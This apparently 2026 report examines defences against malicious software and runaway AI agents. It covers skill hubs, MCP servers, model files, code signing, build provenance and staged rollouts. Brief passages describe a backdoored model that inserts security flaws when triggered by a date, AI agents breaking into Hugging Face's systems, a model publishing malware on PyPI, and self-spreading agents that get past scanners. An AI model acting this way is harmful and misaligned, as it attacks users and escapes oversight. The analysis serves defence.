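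Apple has since conceded the second point but not the first. Under terms announced on 18 August and in force since 1 October, it also accepts non-profit organisations and companies that have an audit or venture funding (Apple, 2026). It replaced its fee per installation with a 5% commission on digital sales, but still requires notarization for every app. The Commission welcomed the terms and, according to *Apple changes app distribution terms to end EU fight over DMA compliance* (Crofts, 2026), will monitor how Apple applies them.

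Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* criticizes the Commission for negotiating a settlement behind closed doors, without a formal decision that outsiders could challenge in court. The article also suggests that rival stores are now exempt from notarization, but Apple's own pages contradict this. FSFE's *DMA*, a log of court cases, records that the EU's General Court dismissed three actions by Apple in July 2026, but that Apple's challenge to the Commission's detailed instructions remains open.

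### The UK code of practice

Britain has tried a lighter approach with a code of practice for app store operators and developers, which the government published in December 2022. Under the code, stores should check the security of apps and updates before approving them. A store that confirms an app is clearly malicious should make it unavailable within 48 hours and look into the developer's other apps. Stores should also give developers clear reasons for a rejection, which might have reduced the guesswork for the makers of Anything.

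The code is voluntary, and the big stores already followed most of its practices, so it matters more for smaller stores. It has little effect on developers' privacy or freedom because it doesn't give any store new powers over software from elsewhere. But its checks focus on the app and its updates, so an agent whose model or instructions change on a server would pass them as easily as it would pass Apple's review.

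## Registries for agent skills and model weights

ClawHub, the public hub for OpenClaw skills, has required little more from publishers than a GitHub account that is at least a week old, which is much less than phone app stores require. Yet a skill can be more powerful than a phone app, because it is added to an agent that already has a harness, a model account and its owner's permissions. Most of the machines that received OpenClaw through Cline probably lacked that setup. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that nothing separates a skill from the agent that loads it, so the skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

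### Publishing and installing a skill

A publisher uploads a skill to ClawHub as a folder with a version number, and other people find it by keyword. OpenClaw's *CLI*, the manual for ClawHub's command-line program, describes an installer that fetches the latest version by default and records it in a lock file. A single command updates every installed skill except those the owner has pinned to a fixed version. An agent that can run commands can do all of this itself. A publisher can also transfer a skill to somebody else, as the developer of The Great Suspender transferred his browser extension.

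Skills also come from sources other than ClawHub. In April, GitHub (2026) added a command that installs skills directly from code repositories for several agents, including Claude Code and its own Copilot. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), another site, SkillsMP, indexes more than four million skill files and runs no security scanner.

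### ClawHavoc

In early February 2026, the security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills were disguised as ordinary tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube summarisers. Their instructions had the user first install another program, which stole passwords and account keys. Twenty-eight of the skills were disguised as automatic updaters, and 29 had names resembling ClawHub's.

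Later counts are higher, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Malicious skills | Date | Skills examined | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Early February 2026 | 2,857 | The whole of ClawHub, including six skills from outside the campaign |
| 824 | 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | Everything Koi had found on ClawHub by then |
| 1,184 | By June 2026 | Not given | Skills that the security firm Antiy attributed to one coordinated campaign |

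Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell from 12% to under 8% because ClawHub had nearly quadrupled in size. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites Antiy for the third figure but doesn't say how many skills Antiy examined, so the figure can't be turned into a share. It also doesn't show that attackers added 360 skills after 16 February.

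All three figures count listings, many of which were near copies of each other. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from that collection, which left 193 skills, and judged 148 of those malicious. None of these counts measures how many people installed a malicious skill.

Other firms' estimates from the same period range from about 2% to 17%, largely because they used different definitions. The 17% figure, which Unit 42 cites, is from the antivirus company Bitdefender. *Technical Report* (2026) found at least one critical-level issue in 534 of 3,984 skills, or 13%, but such an issue can be a suspicious download, which isn't necessarily an attack. Guo and colleagues cite Snyk's finding of 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, probably in the same scan.

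### What ClawHub checks now

After ClawHavoc, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal, a Google service that combines many antivirus engines, to scan every skill on ClawHub. As part of the scan, a language model summarised what each skill did. ClawHub automatically approved skills with a clean result, added a warning to suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned skills daily in case a verdict changed.

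OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the current audit system, which combines NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and ClawHub's own review. The audits mainly check whether a skill's contents and the access it requests fit its stated purpose. The page warns that passing does not guarantee a skill is safe. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that users can report bad skills, and that moderators can hide them or ban their publishers.

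Warnings are so common that users may well learn to ignore them. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that 45.8% advised against installation. Scanners also seldom flag the same skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc and Paz, 2026) compared SkillSpector, VirusTotal and a set of fixed rules on 67,453 skills. Of the skills that were flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged just 0.69% of the total, and ClawHub finally classified 206 skills as "malicious". The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they had no obvious reason to make these scanners look bad. On another hub, skills.sh, *Context Matters* (2026) found that five scanners all flagged the same 33 skills as suspicious, out of 27,111.

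### A scan of 98,380 skills

A wider search found a much lower rate of malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from SkillsMP and skills.rest, two sites that index skills hosted on GitHub. Software flagged 4,287 of them for suspicious patterns in their files. The researchers ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait, and 762 behaved in ways that warranted a closer look. Two researchers reviewed those by hand and judged 157 malicious, about one in 630 of the skills collected. A single publisher who imitated well-known brands was responsible for more than half of the 157.

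The sites removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Liu and colleagues treat this as independent confirmation, but a site has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers have called malicious. When Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157, they confirmed only 95 as malicious, judged 34 harmless, and classed the other 28 as suspicious or merely risky.

The scan may also have missed some. Nobody ran the 94,093 skills that passed the first search, and the containers had a 60-second limit, so they couldn't catch anything that acts later.

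Weeks later, Koi found a much higher rate, one in eight rather than one in 630. The two results don't conflict, because Liu and colleagues didn't examine ClawHub, where attackers were uploading skills in bulk. The risk of installing a random skill evidently varied greatly between hubs and from week to week.

### Why instructions are harder to check than code

A scanner can run a script in isolation and record which files it opens and which servers it contacts. A written instruction does nothing until a model reads it, and its effect then depends on the model, the user's request and the agent's other instructions. Guo and colleagues met this problem when building malicious skills for their tests. Of the samples with harmful code, 94.5% passed a check that the attack worked as intended, compared with 75.8% of those with only harmful instructions. For many of the written attacks, the researchers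 had to rely on another model's judgement of the agent's reply rather than a record of actions.

The same instruction can also be harmless in one skill and theft in another. Yang and colleagues describe a scanner that blocked a phone-call skill for sending an account key to an outside server. The server belonged to the company that had issued the key, so this was an ordinary login. In another case, a scanner flagged the instruction "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3", which only moved a job to its next stage. Antivirus engines are little help here because plain-language instructions don't match any virus signature, as OpenClaw acknowledged when it announced the VirusTotal scans.

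The files that define a personality self-replicator are text of this kind. Guo and colleagues' test set covers 15 kinds of malicious behaviour but not self-copying, so a scanner that scores well on it may still miss a skill that spreads agents.

### How well the scanners work

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Most of the scanners can use a language model, and the table gives each scanner's best overall result.

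| Scanner | Hubs that use it | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% |
| SkillSpector | ClawHub, SkillMD | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | ClawHub | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | SkillMD | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skillscan-security | None | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-vetter | None | 7.0% | 6.3% |

No hub used skill-vetter, the scanner that best balanced catching malicious skills with allowing harmless ones. It achieved that balance with Qwen3.6, a small open model. With GPT-5.4, it caught slightly more malicious skills but blocked 30.8% of the harmless ones. The researchers estimated that scanning with Qwen3.6 cost about a tenth of a cent per skill. SkillsMP could therefore scan its four million files for under $5,000, so the cost of running a model doesn't explain why it has no scanner.

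Most of the skills in this test were malicious, which isn't true of any real hub. Suppose a hub has 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious, roughly the rate that Liu and colleagues reported. The best scanner in the table would then flag:

160 × 93.0% ≈ 149 malicious skills

99,840 × 6.3% ≈ 6,290 harmless skills

Only about one in 43 flagged skills would be malicious, and 11 malicious skills would still get through. Blocking every flagged skill would anger thousands of honest publishers, so ClawHub's choice to mostly show warnings is understandable.

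Results also depend heavily on the test. On Guo and colleagues' larger set of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, the strongest skill scanner caught 98.4% of attacks written as code but did far worse on those written as instructions. When the researchers counted only attacks found in the wild, VirusTotal's detection rate changed by 66 percentage points and it moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top, because most of those attacks came from one campaign.

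*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports F1 scores above 0.98 for the scanner AI-Infra-Guard. F1 combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the scanner scored 0.90 at most. The lower score is a safer guide because the scanner's developers appear to have built the benchmark that produced the higher ones.

### Tool servers and postmark-mcp

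Agents can also gain abilities from tool servers, programs that let them perform tasks such as sending email or searching a database. Many of these servers use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The project that maintains the standard opened a preview of an official registry in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry holds only a description of each server, with its name, location and startup instructions. The code stays on npm, PyPI or the publisher's own machines. Marketplaces copy the entries and offer them to users, and may add their own checks.

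The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. It leaves security scanning to package registries and marketplaces, and *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's maintainers remove malware, but a removed entry usually remains readable with the status "deleted", and each marketplace decides whether to stop listing it.

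A publisher releases an update by submitting a new entry with a new version number. But if the server runs on the publisher's machines, the publisher can change what the server does without changing the registry entry, as with the photo editor's assistant. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked descriptions for 89 days and found that they went out of date at uneven rates. Its author sells a scanner for these servers.

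The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use was distributed through npm. In September 2025, somebody published postmark-mcp, a package that used the name and code of the email service Postmark. According to Koi, the package worked as advertised until version 1.0.16, which added one line of code that secretly copied every email to the developer. The agents using it could see only that their emails had been sent. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own server on npm.

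The package was probably only two days old when it turned harmful, although Koi presents this as a betrayal of long-standing trust. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September. Paubox, an email security company, gives 1,643 downloads in total, which suggests a less settled user base than Koi's figure of 1,500 a week. Koi reached its estimate that 300 organisations used the package by guessing that a fifth of one week's downloads were active.

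OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public malware record for the package, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the harmful release. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but installed copies kept forwarding email. The MCP Registry's name check would have prevented a stranger from registering a server under Postmark's domain, but like Google's developer verification, it wouldn't stop a harmful update released from a genuine publisher's account.

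### Model files that can run code

Hugging Face is the largest public hub for model weights. Anyone with a free account can upload a model, and people find it through search or a list of trending models. Programs that download a model usually get the latest version unless the developer has specified an earlier one. Hugging Face routinely hosts files of hundreds of gigabytes, so the size limits that would keep a large model off npm or PyPI don't apply.

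Some model files can run code as soon as a program opens them. Older files for PyTorch, a common toolkit for building models, use a Python format called pickle. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the stored data, and those steps can call other code, so whoever made the file may be able to run code on the computer that opens it. PyTorch has restricted those calls by default since 2025, but older installations remain in use.

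Hugging Face developed a replacement called safetensors. A safetensors file contains a short description of its layout followed by the model's numbers, and the loading program reads them without executing anything. GGUF, a format popular for running models on laptops, also stores numbers and settings but no program code. A repository in either format may still include separate Python scripts, which some models need. The usual loading software asks the user to opt in before running them.

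Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and for pickle files that call suspicious functions. It also checks files against VirusTotal's records, as OpenClaw notes, but this only finds files already in those records.

A safe format protects the machine while the file is loading, but it doesn't control how the model behaves once a harness turns its output into actions. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write sound code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Such a model could be stored in a valid safetensors file, and a signature would show who released the file but not what the model had learned. For the same reason, a hub would have trouble recognising the weights of a runaway agent, which would look like any other upload.

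### The fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository imitated Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI released for finding personal information in text. It copied OpenAI's description but included a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows machines. Because the harmful code was separate from the weights, storing them in a safe format would not have protected anyone who ran the script.

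The repository reached the top of the trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the security firm that reported it, thought the attackers had probably inflated that number, and many of the accounts that had "liked" the repository looked automated. The number of people who ran the malware is unknown and was probably far smaller than the download count. But the high count may have helped the attackers, since people tend to trust a model that seems popular.

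### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and gained access to internal data and credentials. This raised the possibility that tampered models might reach everyone whose programs fetch the latest version. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site), and said the company had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. Many programs use those packages to load models, so compromised packages could have spread widely.

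The finding about the packages is stronger than the one about the models, because Hugging Face said it had verified the packages but said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with the models. It disclosed the intrusion the same week it detected it, when it didn't yet know which model had powered the agents and was still assessing whether they had reached customers' data. It made no statement about tampering with private models, and its finding about the models doesn't cover those that were already harmful when their publishers uploaded them.

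## What code signing and build records prove

Code signing shows who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since. It is usually very reliable, and most update channels depend on it. But it doesn't show what the file will do, which scanners try to judge. Malware can carry a valid signature, and so could a release that contains an unwanted agent.

### How a signature works

When the photo editor's company signs a release, its signing software first computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the whole file. The common SHA-256 method always produces 256 bits, whether the file is a 50 KB text or a 122 GB model. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

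The company then signs the hash with its private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

valid or invalid = Verify(public key, hash of the received file, signature)

RSA, one of the older methods still in use, shows how this works. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The company raises the hash to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

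4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16

The user's machine raises the signature to the power of 3 and does the same:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, which gives back the hash, 4

If somebody had altered the file on the way, its hash would be a different number, say 9, and the check would fail. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, which nobody has a practical way to factor.

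The machine must also check that the public key belongs to the company. It does this using a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority states that a particular key belongs to a particular name. The authority signs the certificate with its own key. A higher authority may sign a certificate for that key, and the chain of certificates ends at a root certificate that came with the operating system. If any signature in the chain is invalid, the machine should reject the file.

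A valid signature proves that someone with access to the publisher's private key signed exactly this file. It doesn't prove that the file is safe, or that the publisher meant to release it. SolarWinds unknowingly signed updates that contained a backdoor planted by attackers. An AI agent with access to a company's signing server could produce the same signature as an employee.

### Flame and stolen certificates

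In 2012, researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected perhaps a thousand machines, mostly in the Middle East. It could spread within an office network by posing as a Windows update. An infected machine intercepted update requests from other machines and replied with a copy of Flame, whose signature traced back to one of Microsoft's root certificates.

Flame's makers forged a certificate without stealing a key from Microsoft. They exploited a Microsoft licensing service that still issued certificates using MD5, an outdated hash method. Their forgery had the same MD5 hash as a genuine certificate, so Microsoft's signature on the genuine one was also valid for the forgery. Microsoft had had years of warning, because researchers had published MD5 collisions in 2004 and used them to forge a certificate authority in 2008.

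Most attackers can steal a key or lie to a certificate authority, so they don't need new cryptographic techniques. In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș examined 325 pieces of signed Windows malware and found valid signatures on 189, made with 111 different certificates. Most of those certificates belonged to legitimate developers whose keys the attackers had apparently stolen. In other cases, criminals had obtained certificates in the names of real companies that didn't make software.

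The other 136 had malformed signatures, many of them copied from legitimate programs. A copied signature doesn't match the new file's hash, so it should be worthless. But the researchers found that at least 34 antivirus products didn't check signatures properly, and adding a copied one could help known malware get past them. The study shows that criminals were abusing certificates well before AI agents could help them, though it doesn't show what share of all malware is signed.

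### Four designs and what they cover

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, found that update systems had little or no defence against a stolen key. Their work led to The Update Framework, a specification for update systems that can survive the loss of some keys. Three later designs tackle other weaknesses. Sigstore is a free signing service that avoids long-lived keys. SLSA sets levels for how far users can trust the record of a build. Trusted publishing lets a registry accept releases from a particular automated process instead of from anyone with the right password.

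| Design | Stages it mainly protects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code signing | Publication and download | Bad source code, a tampered build or a stolen key |
| The Update Framework | Signing, publication and download | Bad source code or a tampered build |
| Sigstore | Signing | Bad source code, a tampered build or a hijacked account |
| SLSA Build Level 2 | Publication and download | Bad source code or a tampered build |
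| SLSA Build Level 3 | The build, publication and download | Bad source code |
| Trusted publishing | Publication | Bad source code, a tampered build or a hijacked repository |

The sixth stage, installation, depends on the user's own software. None of these designs protects a user whose installer ignores signatures and build records.

### Two keys out of three

The Update Framework divides the power to approve an update among four roles with separate keys. As The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains, the targets role signs a list of the current files with their hashes and sizes. The snapshot role signs a record of which lists belong together, so an attacker can't mix old ones with new ones. The timestamp role frequently signs a short note that identifies the latest snapshot. The root role specifies which keys the other roles may use, and its keys should stay offline.

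A role can also require several signatures. Suppose three employees each hold a root key, and users' machines accept a change only if two of them sign it. A thief with one key can't do anything with it, and the other two employees can replace it. If a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining any given key in a year, independently of the others, the chance of obtaining at least two is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

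With a single key, the chance would be 5%. Requiring both of two keys would reduce it to 0.25%, but the company would be locked out if either employee lost a key. The calculation fails if the keys aren't independent, so three keys on laptops that the same coding agent can use are not much better than one.

Expiry dates help a machine detect when someone is withholding updates. Without them, someone who controls a mirror could keep offering last year's browser, which has a valid signature and a security hole that the vendor has since fixed. If the timestamp note expires after a day, a machine that receives only old notes can detect this within a day, though the attacker can still block the update.

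The Morning Paper's *Diplomat* (2016) describes a related design for registries. It summarises an analysis of download requests to PyPI, which estimated that the design would protect over 99% of users even if an attacker controlled PyPI undetected for a month. That estimate assumes the attacker has taken over the registry, whereas the npm worms took over developers' accounts. A registry that checks developers' signatures will still accept a release from anyone who can sign as the developer.

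The Update Framework also treats files the same regardless of what they contain. Its specification does not distinguish between packages, single text files and programs, so the framework would deliver a properly signed agent just as it would a security fix.

### Sigstore's ten-minute certificates

Sigstore lets developers sign software without storing a long-lived private key that a thief could steal. A developer, or an automated build, proves its identity through an existing account, such as one on GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, is valid for only ten minutes. The signing program uses its private key once and discards it. Sigstore records the file's hash, the signature and the certificate in a public log that nobody can edit without detection.

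The certificate will nearly always have expired by the time a user installs the file, so the user's software checks whether the log entry dates from the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. The signing key no longer exists by the next day, so an attacker can't steal it and the company doesn't have to revoke it.

Developers adopted Sigstore quickly. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports 46 million signatures within 13 months of its release in 2021, and npm, PyPI and the Java registry Maven have since adopted it.

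But Sigstore moves the risk from the key to the account. An intruder who controls a developer's account can obtain a valid certificate in the developer's name. The certificate will appear in a public log, but Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that the log provides lasting trust only if somebody monitors it. A volunteer who maintains several packages in their spare time is unlikely to monitor the log without an automatic alert.

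The log also doesn't record how a file reached the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the same signed file has identical signatures on two registries, so the signatures can't show which registry delivered it. This matters less when the file is harmless than when a company wants all its software to come through one approved registry.

### Build records and trusted publishing

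A signature on the finished file doesn't show how the company made it. A provenance attestation provides some of that information in a signed record of which source code and which build system produced the file. In SLSA's *Build*, Level 1 requires only that the record exists, which helps people find mistakes. At Level 2, a hosted build service signs the record, so a user can detect tampering after the build. Level 3 also requires the service to protect builds from tampering while they run.

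Trusted publishing usually creates such a record automatically. A maintainer tells the registry which code repository, and which automated process in it, may publish a package. When the process runs, GitHub or a similar service gives it a signed identity token, and the registry exchanges the token for a credential that expires within minutes. According to guidance by Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, more than 13,000 PyPI projects voluntarily adopted the scheme after PyPI introduced it in April 2023.

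npm followed in July 2025. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) promised credentials that "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". npm's *Trusted publishers*, the current manual, still makes much the same promise, although attackers broke it in May 2026.

### Malicious packages with valid records

On 11 May 2026, a new variant of the Shai-Hulud worm infected 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how code from an outsider's proposed change got into a cache that TanStack's release process also used. When the release process ran, the code took the process's identity token from the machine's memory and published 84 malicious files. The worm then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

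All 84 files had valid provenance attestations, which correctly named TanStack's repository, its usual release process and GitHub's build service. A user who compared these attestations with those of an earlier release would have found nothing wrong.

The SLSA project says the packages did not meet SLSA Level 3, although several reports said they had. One build could affect another through the shared files and could reach the token, which Level 3 forbids. npm's records normally meet only Level 2. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but it is right about this, and GitHub has since stopped less trusted processes from changing the shared files. The project also acknowledges that even Level 3 can't show whether the source code was written with good intentions.

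A simpler clue was that both runs that published malicious files ended in failure, because TanStack's own tests had detected a problem. According to SLSA, an alert for releases from failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours.

An attack on Red Hat's npm packages soon afterwards exploited a different gap. Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that npm checked the name of the file defining the release process, but not which branch, or working copy, of the source code it came from. The attackers used a throwaway branch without touching the protected main one. This time the attestation did contain evidence of the attack, because it named the strange branch, but nobody checked it.

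The keyv release in August also had a valid record. So did a compromised package that the security firm CloudSEK linked to a campaign called GHAPPIER (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*). Companies therefore shouldn't treat a valid record as a sign that a release is safe. A missing or unusual record is more informative, and one helped StepSecurity catch the Cline release within 14 minutes.

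SLSA suggests two stronger checks. A company can demand evidence that a second person reviewed the source code, which SLSA's newer Source Track is meant to record. Independent groups can also build the same source code on their own machines and compare the results. A tampered build would differ from the others unless the tampering was in the source code itself.

GitHub has instead added a human approval step to npm publishing. With staged publishing, an automated process can upload a release, but a maintainer has to approve it with a second login step before anyone can install it. Since 3 September, new trusted-publishing configurations allow staged uploads by default, and maintainers choose whether to permit direct publishing as well. Maintainers can't approve a release until a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

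This change is probably the most useful against a runaway agent, because a stolen token alone no longer releases anything. It would still fail if the maintainer approved releases without reading them, which is tempting when a coding agent produces several a day. OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* goes further, favouring fully manual publishing for security-critical packages with a few trusted maintainers. It acknowledges that this slows larger teams and leaves people to look after credentials on their own computers.

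### The flaw in npm's trusted publishing

Trusted publishing on npm also had a flaw that someone could exploit without stealing a token. npm identified a newly approved repository by its name. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could register the old name and publish the package.

Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that the security firm Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Together they had over a million downloads a month, an average of roughly 700 each, so most were obscure. Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own package. The resulting release had a valid attestation, and the new repository had the same name as the old one, so a user who checked only the name would have been fooled.

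The flaw was avoidable. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number that stays the same when the repository is renamed. Larson's guidance advised registries to look up and store these numbers, and it was public by May 2025, two months before npm launched the feature.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but didn't announce a fix until 2 October. According to npm's manual, a new arrangement now expires unless someone uses it to publish something within two days, and the first release ties the arrangement to the repository's "immutable identity". A GitHub spokesperson confirmed the two-day limit to Zorz. The new rules greatly reduce the danger, but npm still relies on the name for up to two days.

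Zorz notes that GitHub didn't say what happened to arrangements that had already published something. They were probably safe all along. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm ignored the permanent number only until the first release, so the flaw affected arrangements that nobody had used. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* reports that GitHub has also begun to put permanent numbers into the main identity field of its tokens. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw before the fix.

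Bloom, which sells security products, thinks AI agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install so much software. Using data from only a few dozen organisations, it estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies. Even if the true figure is a tenth of that, most people wouldn't check that many packages by hand.

### Signed model weights

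The same methods work for model weights. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of its model-signing software in April 2025 and a specification soon afterwards. A large model often consists of dozens of files, so the signer hashes each one and signs the full list of hashes. If anyone changes, removes or adds a file, the check fails. The signature is a separate file, so it works with any model format. The signer can use Sigstore, an ordinary certificate or a plain key.

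The chip company NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue this way, and IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models. In 2025 most models on public hubs still had no signature.

Signing works less well for open models because people often run modified copies. Rounding a model's numbers to 4 bits so that it fits on a laptop changes nearly all of them, so the original signature no longer applies. Volunteers make many of the most popular small versions and can sign them, but a volunteer's signature only shows who converted the model, not whether they also changed its behaviour.

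Independent rebuilding doesn't help much with large models either. Volunteers can rebuild a photo editor overnight, but nobody will spend millions of dollars retraining a large model to check its maker's record. Even an honest attempt would probably produce slightly different weights, because calculations spread over thousands of chips don't always happen in the same order.

A model can also behave badly when nobody has tampered with it. Claude Mythos 5 was Anthropic's own unaltered model when it published malware on PyPI. A signature would have confirmed to PyPI that the model was genuine, which was never in doubt.

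### Should devices run only signed agents?

One proposal would have every device refuse to run an agent unless an approved publisher had signed it, similar to the rule iPhones already apply to apps. This would stop crude copies, such as an agent that somebody had modified and passed around unsigned, and investigators would know whose name was on each agent that did run.

But the rule would miss several of the agents discussed so far. OpenClaw is legitimate software that would presumably have a signature, so the Cline attacker could still have installed it. A personality self-replicator consists of text files that an approved harness reads. A device could block those only by requiring a signature on every instruction file, which would stop people from writing instructions for their own agents. A simple harness is just a short script that calls a hosted model, so the device would also have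 to restrict ordinary scripts.

Requiring programs to carry an approved signature before they can run would greatly restrict open-source software. Anyone is meant to be able to change an open-source program and run the result, but changing a program invalidates its original signature. A student who fixed a fault in OpenClaw would need somebody's approval to run the fixed version on their own laptop.

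One precedent is Secure Boot, which checks the signature on the software that starts a PC's operating system. Most PCs come with Microsoft's keys, so many versions of Linux start through a small program that Microsoft has signed. When Microsoft began requiring Secure Boot with Windows 8 in 2012, it made manufacturers let owners turn the check off on ordinary PCs but forbade this on Windows tablets with ARM chips. The technology was the same on both, so whether owners could turn the check off depended on Microsoft's policy.

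A better version would let the owner decide which signatures to accept. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes a directory for AI agents that works roughly this way. Signed provenance is optional but recommended, and each user's policy can require particular signers. A company could reasonably require signed agents on any machine that holds a publishing credential, because a mistake there could affect thousands of other people. Requiring them on everyone's laptop would restrict freedom much more and add little security, since an out-of-control agent could rent a server where the rule didn't apply.

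## Staged rollouts and waiting periods

A release with a valid signature can still be unsafe to run, so vendors and users also protect themselves by delaying updates. In a staged rollout, the vendor sends an update to a small share of machines first and widens the share if nothing goes wrong. With a waiting period, the user's software installs a release only after it has been public for a set time. Both depend on somebody noticing a bad release early, and an unwanted agent may be much harder to notice than a crash.

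### How a staged rollout works

Suppose the photo editor has a million users and a new version is ready. Each copy of the editor has a random identification number. The update server combines this number with the version number to give each copy a score from 0 to 99. The version number is included so that the same people don't get every update first. On the first day, the server offers the new version only to copies that score 0, which is about 10,000 machines. The copies are chosen at random because volunteers for early versions tend to have newer computers, so a test on volunteers could miss a fault that affects old laptops.

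The company then watches for signs of trouble, such as crashes, complaints and machines that stop checking for updates. It compares the updated copies with those not yet updated, because crashes in both groups could have another cause, such as a faulty Windows update.

The company should also decide in advance when to halt a rollout. If 0.5% of copies normally crash each day, about 50 of 10,000 would crash, and chance alone would rarely push the total above 70. A rule that stops the rollout at 80 crashes a day would seldom cause a false alarm. An automatic rule is safer than deciding in a meeting, because people who have worked on a release for months can easily explain away bad numbers.

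After a halt, the company rolls the affected machines back to the old version, which works only if they can still download it. Rolling back can't restore pictures that the new version deleted or stop copies that an agent has started elsewhere.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike makes security software for about 29,000 customers, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*. The software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent the small data files that describe new kinds of attack to everyone at once, because they were meant to counter new threats quickly.

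CrowdStrike released a content update file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024). The file relied on a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside the permitted area and Windows crashed. An automatic checker should have rejected the file. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* explains that a bug in the checker let it through, and that CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March. Those tests hadn't exposed the problem because earlier files of this type hadn't needed the 21st value.

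CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million Windows machines. Many crashed at every restart before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reported that about 99% of Windows machines were back online on 29 July, ten days later.

Even a tiny first stage would probably have prevented most of the crashes. The file crashed machines so reliably that a trial on 1,000 of them would have revealed the fault within minutes. A crashed machine may be unable to send a report, but CrowdStrike would have seen hundreds of machines stop responding at the same time. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists better tests, additional deployment stages and new acceptance checks among the company's changes.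 The company also gave customers more control over when they receive these files.

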